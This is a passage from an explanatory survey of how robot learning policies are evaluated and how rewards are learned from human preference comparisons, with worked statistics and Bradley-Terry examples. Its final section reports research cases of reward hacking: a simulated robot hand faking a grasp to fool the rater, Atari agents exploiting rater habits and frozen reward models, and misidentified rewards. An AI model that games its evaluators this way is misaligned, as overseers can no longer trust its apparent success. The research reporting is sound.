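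Comparing two policies takes even more data. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, these results give only about an 89% chance that the first policy is better. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would leave almost no doubt, so the paper recommends reporting the number of trials as well as the percentage.

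According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the Hopper, 356 episodes amount to 47 minutes of simulated time, which a program can check easily but a person would find tedious to watch. The survey also describes a method that checks results as they come in and can stop early, so it needs up to 32% fewer trials.

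Large differences in success rate can be detected with far fewer trials than small ones. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) tested real robot arms 30 times on each task and judged success by written criteria, such as whether a gear stayed seated after the robot let go. On the gear task, one method succeeded 25 times and the next best 11 times. Their Wilson intervals, 66–93% and 22–54%, don't overlap.

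All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. In a simulator, a policy with no randomness that always starts from the same position produces the same rollout every time, and a hundred successes count as only one trial, so the starting positions have to vary.

A success rate from 1,000 rollouts of a single trained policy is precise for that policy, but it doesn't show what would happen if the researchers trained the robot again. Henderson and colleagues trained the Half-Cheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance factors. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves were so far apart that, by a standard test, they appeared to come from different algorithms.

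### The best rollout and the average one

A robot that lands a flip in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of landing at least one flip in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A researcher who records ten rollouts and publishes the best will therefore usually have a video of a successful flip, and it will look the same as one from a robot that never misses. The video shows that the flip is possible, but the average over all ten rollouts is a much better measure of how the robot normally behaves.

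Henderson and colleagues consider the maximum return inadequate for comparing algorithms, because training is unstable and a policy can perform well briefly and then get worse. They also found the average misleading unless the paper reports the spread between training runs. Picking the best of several saved policies is reasonable if the plan is to use that policy, but its success rate should then be measured on new rollouts, because it was probably lucky as well as good in the rollouts used to select it.

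### Measurement errors that more data won't fix

A test can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to sample size. Bora found several such errors while testing the simulated humanoid that twisted its waist to the limit.

Bora used a measure of foot height to see whether the robot was learning to lift a leg. During training it read 61–69% of the target, but this was due to *exploration noise*, the random variation that training algorithms add to each action so that the agent tries new things. When Bora ran the policy without the noise, the robot didn't lift the foot at all. The noise moved the ankle's target by about 40 degrees, enough to tip the foot onto its toe and raise the foot's centre of mass. The foot was still on the ground, carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Averaging over more training episodes would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely.

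Bora's fix is to test the policy with the noise turned off and to count the foot's height only while the foot carries less than one newton of force.

The robot also passed the test that controlled the difficulty of training, even though it didn't lift its leg. The program made the task harder whenever the average error, over all the tracked joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The hip of the leg that should have lifted missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average error was only 0.06–0.07 radians. With ten joints, one that is off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the movement adds just 0.03 radians to the average. The robot passed the test all seven times, and the program raised the difficulty each time. Checking for falls didn't reveal the problem either, because the robot kept both feet on the floor and stayed upright. Bora recommends testing the largest error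 among the joints that are supposed to move, and recording how often robots fail the test, because a test that no robot fails can't show whether a robot has the skill.

In a balance test, Bora reset a group of simulated robots together, waited a fixed time, pushed them all sideways, and counted how many fell. Oddly, a push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%.

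The result was caused by timing, because a push is more dangerous at some points in the stride than at others. The robots had all started together, so every push of a given size arrived at about the same point in the stride. Adding more robots would only have repeated the test at that same point. If each test used 32 robots, the Wilson intervals for the two results would be 72–95% and 34–66%, so the usual statistics would have supported the false conclusion that weaker pushes are more dangerous.

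Bora then gave each robot a random push time within a one-second window, longer than a full stride. The results became sensible.

| Push | Fell while walking | Fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

These figures combine pushes from four directions. The original test had also suggested the robot was much weaker on one side, but that difference disappeared.

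Bora's program also combined the results from different directions incorrectly. It reported the largest push that caused no falls in the best direction, even though 38% of the robots fell when the push came from another direction. To claim that a robot survives a certain push in every direction, a researcher has to use the result for the worst direction, which means taking the minimum over directions.

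All of this comes from one author, one training seed and one simulated robot, so the errors might be larger or smaller elsewhere. But their causes don't depend on the seed. For example, any test that pushes synchronised walkers at the same moment will sample only one point in the stride. None of the fixes requires extra training.

### A person as the measuring instrument

Someone has to watch a robot flip to judge how well it did, and that person can disagree sharply with a carefully written reward formula. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, the annotator and the hand-written reward agreed on only 60.7% of the pairs without ties. That result is for a drone flying a vertical circle, called a powerloop, rather than for a walking robot.

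The reward favoured movement along the circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane and jerky commands. The annotator watched 1,064 pairs of short simulated clips and gave usable answers for 1,000, including 76 ties. In the other 924, the annotator preferred the clip with the higher reward 561 times (61%). The Wilson interval for that rate is about 58–64%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance.

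The annotator had designed the reward, so inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* attributes it to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to score one step at a time. The choice of clips may also have contributed. The program selected many of the pairs because its reward models' predictions for them differed, and those pairs were presumably harder to judge than random ones.

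The policy trained on the annotator's choices flew the powerloop in simulation and, without further training, on a real 220-gram drone. The researchers also used human comparisons alone to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

However, the policy trained on the hand-written reward also flew the powerloop on the real drone. A reward can therefore differ from its designer's judgement on almost 40% of comparisons and still produce a policy that completes the task, at least when completion is judged yes or no. The disagreement is more likely to affect how well the drone flies, which no independent panel judged. The paper includes photographs of the real flights but doesn't report how many attempts succeeded.

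### Benchmarks that treat the proxy as the truth

Human answers are slow to collect, so researchers usually use scripted teachers to test methods that learn from comparisons. They hide a benchmark's hand-coded reward, r, from the agent and let the scripted teacher use it to answer the comparisons. The agent trains on a reward learned from those answers, and the researchers score the agent by its average return under r.

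Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this procedure into a standard benchmark. Its main score is

average return of the agent trained on comparisons ÷ average return of an agent trained directly on r

A score of 1 means that training the agent on the comparisons worked as well as training it on the formula. This is a good test of how efficiently a method can recover a known reward, and researchers can repeat it many times at little cost. It can't show that the agent does what a person would want, because r is used both to train the agent and to score it.

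In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues trained the Walker with a scripted teacher and scored it on the benchmark's reward, which they call the ground truth. That same reward gave the maximum score to their Walker that walked on one leg. A method that taught the one-legged walk would therefore score higher than one that taught a natural walk at slightly below the target speed.

*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents its method as a remedy for reward hacking and tests it on the Walker and the Cheetah with scripted teachers. Its agents earned more of the hidden reward, r, than agents trained with earlier methods. This is evidence that REBEL's agents weren't exploiting errors in the learned reward at the expense of r. But if r itself rewards a bad gait, a higher return could just as well mean more of that gait.

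*B-Pref* tries to make its teachers more human. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip pairs or call ties. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds teachers whose mistakes depend on what is in the clips, for example when two clips look very similar. These teachers are useful for testing whether a method can cope with unreliable answers. But a teacher that errs 10% of the time still agrees with r on 90% of pairs, compared with 61% for the drone annotator. The annotator's disagreements also weren't simply mistakes about r. A person who dislikes a one-legged walk is judging by a different goal from the one r encodes, and adding random errors to r's answers can't reproduce that difference.

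Replacing the scripted teacher with people doesn't fully solve the problem if the hand-coded reward still provides the final score. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two kinds of teacher on several tasks. The agent taught by people scored slightly higher on one Hopper task (109.3 compared with 105.7) and clearly lower on one Walker task (90.8 compared with 108.1). The Walker score doesn't show whether people taught the agent worse or taught it a gait that they preferred but the formula scored too low.

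Robot-arm benchmarks partly avoid this problem because they include a separate test of success. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues scored arm tasks, such as pressing a button, by how often the robot succeeded instead of by return. The standard walking tasks have no such test. Researchers could write one that counts the steps taken on each leg, or ask people to vote on videos, as *ICPL* did for humanoid jumps.

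## Learning the reward from human comparisons

A person who can judge a finished rollout can also judge short clips while the robot is still learning. Christiano and colleagues used such judgements to replace the hand-written reward. They argued that people can recognise some behaviours they can neither write as a formula nor demonstrate. Almost anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but few could write a good reward for one, and nobody has practised moving the three hinges of a one-legged Hopper.

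Demonstration was a little more useful than this suggests. Gandhi and colleagues later used a YouTube video of a person to teach a Hopper to flip, but they still needed someone to rate how closely the robot's movements matched the video.

No one can score every step of a long training run, so Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict a person's judgements and used it to score everything the person didn't see. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

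### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The policy controls the robot, and a standard algorithm (TRPO) adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts short clips from the recordings and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the clip in which better things happen, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far, and the updated model scores the robot's next attempts.

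For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used clips lasting 1.5 seconds. Single frames worked much worse for the same number of answers. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was no longer a problem.

The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they found it much easier to get consistent answers about which of two clips was better. In one test on the robot tasks, the reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from each clip's exact score under the benchmark's reward, which a program supplied. This is probably because the scores varied enormously in size, which made them hard to predict.

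A quarter of the comparisons were of the untrained robot's behaviour. Once training began, comparisons became less frequent, falling to half the initial rate after two million steps. The reward model needs to be reasonable from the start, but it also has to keep learning as the robot discovers new movements. Robots trained using only early comparisons sometimes behaved bizarrely.

### One comparison in numbers

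The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. Let R_A be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A) = exp(R_A) ÷ [ exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ]

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

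Training adjusts the network to make the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible. It does this by minimising

loss = −[ μ_A × log P(A) + μ_B × log P(B) ]

added up over all the comparisons. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. The program throws away comparisons that the person couldn't judge.

Suppose that clip A shows the Hopper turning backwards in the air, clip B shows it falling on its face, and the current model gives them totals of 3 and 1. Then

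P(A) = e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) = 20.09 ÷ (20.09 + 2.72) ≈ 0.88

The table shows the effect of each possible answer. The last column is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, which measures how strongly the answer pushes clip A's total up or down. The push on clip B's total is equal and opposite.

| Answer | Loss | Push on clip A's total |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.13 | +0.12 |
| B is better | 2.13 | −0.88 |
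| Tie | 1.13 | −0.38 |
| Can't tell | Not used | None |

The more surprising a human's answer is, the more it changes the reward model. Even the expected answer slightly widens the gap in predicted reward, because the model had assigned it a probability of only 88%.

The person judges the whole clip, so a single answer doesn't show which steps were good. The model learns this from hundreds of comparisons. If a deep crouch keeps appearing in the clips people prefer, the model learns to give crouching a high reward, even if nobody has thought about crouching. The result is a dense reward, which makes learning easier for the same reason a good hand-written one does.

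Comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Adding five points to every step raises R_A and R_B equally if the clips are the same length, so P(A) stays the same. Christiano and colleagues fixed the level by rescaling the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. The level could have mattered if falling ended an episode, because a robot that loses points at every step would score best by falling quickly. But they had removed early endings, so all episodes were the same length and adding a constant to every step couldn't favour one policy over another.

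### Careless answers and useful questions

Under the plain formula, the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to

0.9 × P(A) + 0.05

In the example above, the probability falls only from 0.88 to 0.84. The change matters much more when the model is very confident. If clip A's total is 10 points higher and the person picks B, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and a nearly maximal push to reverse the ranking. With the allowance, the loss is about 3, and the push is less than a thousandth as strong. A single mistaken choice therefore has little effect on the reward model. The drawback is that a confidently wrong model is also slow to correct.

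They also trained three reward models and averaged their predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the answers, so their predictions tended to agree for familiar movements and differ for unfamiliar ones. The program collected ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions differed most. For example, a pair is a good candidate if the models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but a poor one if all three give it 50%, because they already agree that the clips are about equally good.

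The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement was mixed, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation, since the ideal question is the one whose answer would improve the robot most, and disagreement doesn't measure that.

### Results on eight standard tasks

The first experiments used eight MuJoCo tasks that already had hand-written rewards. Five were locomotion tasks: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah and Ant. The others involved balancing one or two pendulums and reaching for a target with an arm. When an agent learned from human answers, Christiano and colleagues hid the reward from it and used the reward only to measure the results. They compared training on 700 human answers with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, and with ordinary training on the reward.

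With 700 answers from the scripted teacher, the agents nearly matched ordinary training on all eight tasks, although their results varied more. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. This is surprising, because the learned reward came entirely from comparisons based on the true one. The researchers attribute the result to the reward model learning to reward behaviour that usually leads to high reward, which guides learning better than the original formula does.

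Human answers were usually slightly less useful than scripted ones. Depending on the task, they were between half as efficient and equally efficient, so at worst 700 human answers would be about as useful as 350 scripted ones. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour.

The Ant was an exception, with human answers working much better than scripted ones. The written instructions probably explain this. They told raters to look first for an Ant that was standing upright or, failing that, had its centre as high as possible, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

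A rule of this kind is hard to express as a sum of points. If a formula gives one point for being upright and one for each metre per second, a robot tumbling along at 3 m/s scores higher than one standing still. A rater following the instructions would always choose the standing robot. The reward model still assigns points, but training can fit them to the rater's choices, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

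The Ant result therefore reflects the designer's instructions as well as people's own judgement. The designer had decided that standing mattered most and written that into the instructions. The task still had to be specified, but two sentences of English were enough, with no need for a formula.

For most of the tasks, including four of the five locomotion tasks, the raters were contractors who didn't know the robots or the algorithm. One of the researchers rated the Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, whereas the other results are averages of five runs. The single runs are enough to show that people with no special training can teach these robots to walk and run, but not to measure precisely how much better or worse human teachers are than a scripted one.

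### A backflip and a run on one leg

The method is most useful when no reward exists. Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper to backflip with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They report that it learned to consistently flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The 900 pairs of clips come to 45 minutes of video, so the person saw very little of what the robot did.

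They also taught the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour. The raters wanted this gait, though one-legged walking was a fault when a Walker learned it from a hand-written reward. Raters can use the same method to encourage a gait or get rid of it.

### More learning from each answer

Nine hundred answers is a lot to teach one behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues reduced the number by making better use of the person's time and the robot's experience.

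An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls, and a person shown two clips of twitching has little to say about either. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period in which the robot explores without any feedback. It earns a reward of

log (distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

where the neighbours are states that the robot has already visited and k is a fixed whole number. A familiar position has close neighbours and earns little, while an unusual one earns more. In the experiments this lasted 10,000 steps, by which time the robot had tried a range of movements worth comparing.

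The other main change was to reuse old experience. TRPO learns from recent attempts and then discards them. PEBBLE uses the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, which stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and learns from them repeatedly. This is normally risky when the reward is changing. Suppose an early reward model gave a crouch −0.2 points, but the new model gives it +0.4 because later comparisons showed that crouching was useful. The stored crouch would still be scored −0.2, and the robot would learn to avoid crouching. To prevent this, PEBBLE recalculates the reward for every step in the buffer whenever the reward model changes.

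Lee and colleagues tested the method on the Control Suite's Walker, Cheetah and four-legged Quadruped, running each experiment ten times. With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, the robots did as well as robots that SAC trained on the benchmark's reward. Lee and colleagues also built an updated version of the 2017 method, but even with up to 2,100 answers it didn't match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. On the Quadruped, recalculating old rewards improved the results greatly, and the exploration period improved them further.

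PEBBLE taught a Hopper to backflip using 50 human comparisons, which would take less than five minutes to answer at the pace of the 2017 contractors. With another 200, it taught the Quadruped to wave a front leg, and the researchers could choose which one.

The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 is impressive, but it isn't a controlled measurement because the two experiments used different learning algorithms, raters and ways of choosing questions. Neither paper reports how many flips the robot landed or how often it failed, so the 50-comparison flip might have been better or worse than the earlier one.

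### A reward that remembers earlier steps

Both methods reward each step based only on the robot's current state and action, so their rewards can't distinguish a double backflip from two single ones, and neither can OpenAI's hand-written formula.

*Preference Transformer* describes a reward model that can take earlier steps into account. It is a *transformer*, the type of neural network used in language models, and it reads a clip as a sequence. It replaces the simple total R_A with

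w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward r_t depends on every step of the clip up to step t, so it can reflect how far the robot has already turned. The weight w_t depends on the whole clip and represents how much step t affects the person's choice. For example, a fall may decide a comparison even if it lasts only a few frames. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry version.

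The Hopper couldn't learn the double backflip from a step-by-step reward. To teach it, the researchers used PEBBLE's exploration and recalculation and asked 300 questions in three rounds of 100. They also published a video of a triple backflip.

In a larger test, agents learned only from existing recordings of Hoppers and Walkers. The table shows their average scores on four sets of recordings. Scores are based on the benchmark's reward, with 0 matching random movement and 100 matching an expert policy.

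| Source of the reward | Human answers | Scripted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores each step separately | 62.4 | 79.6 |
| Older type of network with memory | 71.0 | 85.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 83.7 | 80.1 |

An agent trained directly on the benchmark's reward scored 84.4. The step-by-step model did much worse with human answers than with scripted ones, as we would expect if people pay attention to the order of events. The scripted teacher adds up a reward for each step, so a model that does the same can learn its answers more easily.

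However, most of the difference between the two models on human answers comes from one set of Hopper recordings, where Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the step-by-step model 11.6, with a standard deviation of about 30 over eight runs. The models were nearly equal on the two sets of Walker recordings. The memory clearly helped with double flips, but the evidence that it is needed for ordinary running is weaker.

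Under the instructions for the Walker, raters had to mark down a clip if the robot was about to fall or walked abnormally, for example on one leg. The benchmark's reward has no such rule, so some of the disagreement between people and the scripted teacher was deliberate.

### How strong the case is

The experiments on standard tasks are the better evidence, because the hidden reward independently measures whether the robot learned. There is no such measure for the new behaviours, which were the backflips, the one-legged run and the leg waving. The researchers gave the feedback for these themselves and then presented videos of the results. They knew how the algorithm worked and what kind of answer would help it, and they could have stopped when the robot looked right. A video can show that the robot did a backflip, but not how many training runs failed first.

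*Preference Transformer* argues for expert raters on the grounds that control tasks need better feedback than language tasks, crowdsourced answers can be noisy, and expert feedback is closer to how the method would be used in practice. This is reasonable if engineers will train the robots, but less helpful if ordinary users are meant to teach them, which was one of the 2017 paper's stated goals. OpenAI says the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

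Gandhi and colleagues come closest to an independent test of the backflip. Their comparison agent, trained with the 2017 method, managed only one flip, but it had far fewer labels than the 2017 robot, especially after learning began. It received only 150 comparisons in that period, while the 2017 robot received about 675 of its 900 then, if the team kept to its usual practice of collecting one quarter before training.

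This difference probably matters. A robot moving at random rarely gets most of the way through a flip, so early comparisons can teach the model which way to fall but very little about landing. The single flip suggests that the method can do poorly on a small budget, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

### Human raters and legged robots since 2025

Recent studies have begun to use outside raters, though often for only part of the experiment. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people the same 105 pairs of simulated gaits for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They asked which gait in each pair was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt.

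When the two gaits were about equally close to the reference, people answered "can't decide" around 60% of the time. As the difference grew, they chose more often, and beyond a certain point all five people always chose. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the hardest pairs. They took about seven seconds per answer, roughly twice as long as in 2017.

PEBBLE can ask people about the pairs for which its predicted preference probability is closest to 50%, because those answers should be the most informative. If the reward model is reasonably accurate, those are also the pairs that people find hardest to judge. Kadokawa and colleagues' program instead learns which pairs people can tell apart and favours those. It also trains a fresh policy after every update so that the gaits differ more. It needed fewer questions than the earlier methods they tested, including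 PEBBLE.

But a simulated annotator answered those questions, because having people label everything would have taken too long. The researchers used the human study to decide how different two gaits had to be before the simulated annotator could choose between them. Its preferences were for a fixed target height and tilt, which a formula can describe.

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) asked five participants to describe two behaviours each, such as "playful" or "nervous", for Pupper, a small four-legged robot. A language model suggested four ways of moving, the participant ranked them, and the program used the ranking to choose a final gait. Ranking four candidates is equivalent to answering six pairwise comparisons.

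Participants rated the results 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.0 when the four candidates were random and 3.9 when the language model alone chose the gait. They preferred the combined method about 77% of the time. In a separate study, 11 people watched videos of five set emotions and also preferred the combined method, 76% of the time.

Real users judged a real robot, but the task was much easier than learning a backflip from scratch. The robot had already learned to trot, pace and bound from a hand-designed reward, and the users' rankings only determined five numbers, for speed, pitch and the choice of gait. This is a practical way to adjust a robot that can already walk, and it avoids hours of training, but it can't produce movements that the robot didn't learn from the original reward.

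People may also want different things from the same robot. If one rater always prefers the faster clip and another always the calmer one, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when both clips have the same total reward. A single reward model trained on both people's answers would then learn nothing about speed. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a separate reward model for each person, then a set of policies that balance those rewards in different proportions.

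The researchers tested LEMUR on a simulated cheetah with two human teachers, who each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary agent on each teacher's answers alone. The agent whose teacher wanted speed took long, bounding strides, while the agent whose teacher wanted calm, low-effort movement adopted a crouched gait that covered less ground. LEMUR learned from both teachers at once and produced a set of policies, including one the researchers describe as balancing the two preferences. The teachers were again the researchers themselves. They say the experiment shows only that the method is feasible with human feedback, and they recommend a larger study with independent participants.

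In the user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. One showed pairs of clips, and the other let them explore and compare whole groups. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, although participants found the pairs easier to use. If the interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still win at least seven sessions about 17% of the time, and the paper doesn't claim statistical significance.

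Other recent work uses fewer human answers or none. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep a hand-written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction to it:

reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

For the Walker and Quadruped, the hand-written part of the reward covered only keeping the torso upright. This gave the robots a sensible start, and they learned from fewer comparisons than PEBBLE needed, though in these locomotion tests a script made the comparisons instead of a person. The correction can't exceed one point in either direction, while the hand-written part has a standard deviation of about one. The correction can therefore outweigh ordinary errors in the formula, but if a loophole earns three points above average, it can only reduce that to two.

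*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) is about differences between users, but its tests on the Hopper, Walker, Ant and Half-Cheetah also rely on scripted users with artificial mistakes. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the human rater with a language model, which compared a simulated four-legged robot's movements separately for speed, stability and smoothness. The robot tracked its commanded speed at least as well as one trained on an expert's reward. The language model read numbers from the simulator instead of watching the robot, so this method is closer to writing a reward in English than to asking whether a gait looks right.

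## How learned rewards go wrong

A reward model is also a proxy, in this case for what a rater approves of after watching a short clip. The agent may learn behaviour that only looks right on camera, or movements that no rater has seen and that the model scores too highly.

### Fooling the rater

In its 2017 blog post, OpenAI describes researchers trying to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

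The robot could learn this trick without any notion of a rater. The rater presumably preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, so the reward model learned to score that position highly. The score accurately predicted the rater's choices. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick, so the researchers had to change the picture instead. OpenAI doesn't report how often the trick appeared or how well the robot grasped afterwards. A side view of the Hopper hides much less, because the robot moves in a single plane.

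Raters can also reward the wrong thing even when they see a clip clearly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of expert play and comparisons between clips. They told their contract raters to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. This sometimes gave the agent a reason to drop the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a rater penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

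Rewarding progress can help, as it did when Christiano and colleagues used human raters for Enduro. But a rater who rewards progress is in effect writing a shaping reward, without a formula that can be checked for loops. Raters also made clear mistakes on 5–10% of comparisons, which did little damage in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

### When the feedback stops

A reward model can fail even if every answer it learns from is correct. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. A scripted teacher answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and usually 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents did badly. As they improved, they reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the model had captured only part of the true reward.

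In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips contain many lost points and very few won ones. A model trained on them can learn that missing is bad without learning that winning a point is better than continuing the rally.

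Adding later comparisons doesn't make a reward model safe to reuse. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game, after 6,800 comparisons, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose dramatically.

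One weakness of the learned rewards was their timing. They matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, so an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a model gives a reward just before the agent picks up a treasure, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the treasure and backing away.

When feedback continues during training, a rater sees the exploit once it becomes common and rates it poorly. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the rater's answers contained mistakes, but they found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Most of their experiments used a scripted teacher with access to the true score, so it could recognise any exploit that lost points, whereas a human rater would have kept approving the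 hand in front of the camera.

Continuing feedback also requires a person to be available for much longer than the labelling itself takes. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 answers per hour, at which 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. But their raters answered a batch roughly every six hours while the agent trained, and at that pace a full run lasts about ten days.

### Learning the wrong cause

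A reward model can't easily distinguish between two quantities that rise together in its training clips. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies how often this leads to bad behaviour.

The researchers began with an expert policy trained on a task's true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which produced recordings that ranged from excellent to useless. A program used the true reward to pick the better recording in every pair, and a neural network learned to predict these choices. The researchers then trained a new agent on the reward the network had learned. They call a learned reward *misidentified* if it predicts comparisons well but produces an agent that does badly on the true reward.

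Poor training could also produce a bad agent, so they compared the learned reward's scores for the new agent and for one trained on the true reward. If the worse agent gets the higher learned score, the learned reward is at fault. For the Half-Cheetah, the agent trained on the true reward scored 3,447 on that reward.

| Comparisons | Accuracy on validation pairs | True return of new agent | Learned return of new agent | Learned return of agent trained on true reward |
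|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,627 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 2,968 | 684 | 676 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 1,237 | 191 | 816 |

With 780 comparisons, the reward model gave the slower Cheetah a much higher score, although it predicted 97% of the validation comparisons correctly. With 52,326 comparisons, the new agent did even worse, but the reward model correctly gave the other agent a higher score. The second result was a training failure, and more or better-tuned training would probably have helped. Tien and colleagues think the Half-Cheetah is a relatively easy case because its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly as an input.

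More data did not fix the problem in the three main tasks, which used robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot has to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. These results are for 52,326 comparisons, which would take a person about 70 hours to make at the Atari pace.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
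|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in metres, negative when the spoon is behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|x|, which is highest at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to −x. The two are equal whenever x is positive, so the recordings gave little evidence of which was correct. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −0.2 but −x is +0.2, so the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

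The Reacher learned to fold its arm and spin. In the recordings, high joint speeds went with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds this hardly affected its predictions, but an arm spinning very fast could earn more reward from speed than from reaching the target. Removing joint angles and speeds from the network's inputs greatly improved the result. The same approach didn't fix the feeding robot, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the task depends on.

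Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward model's inputs omitted information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the inputs included that information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so information about the food was needed to judge the task but not to perform it.

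Tien and colleagues tried two general remedies. The first was a penalty for leaving the range of the training recordings, which made the results worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. The penalty used a classifier that they trained in advance and kept fixed, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues kept updating theirs. The second was to compare the agent's latest attempts with earlier ones and retrain the reward model, which they did 50 times. The model still predicted comparisons well, and the agent still performed poorly. They describe this test as preliminary, but it is evidence that continuing feedback does not reliably fix the problem.

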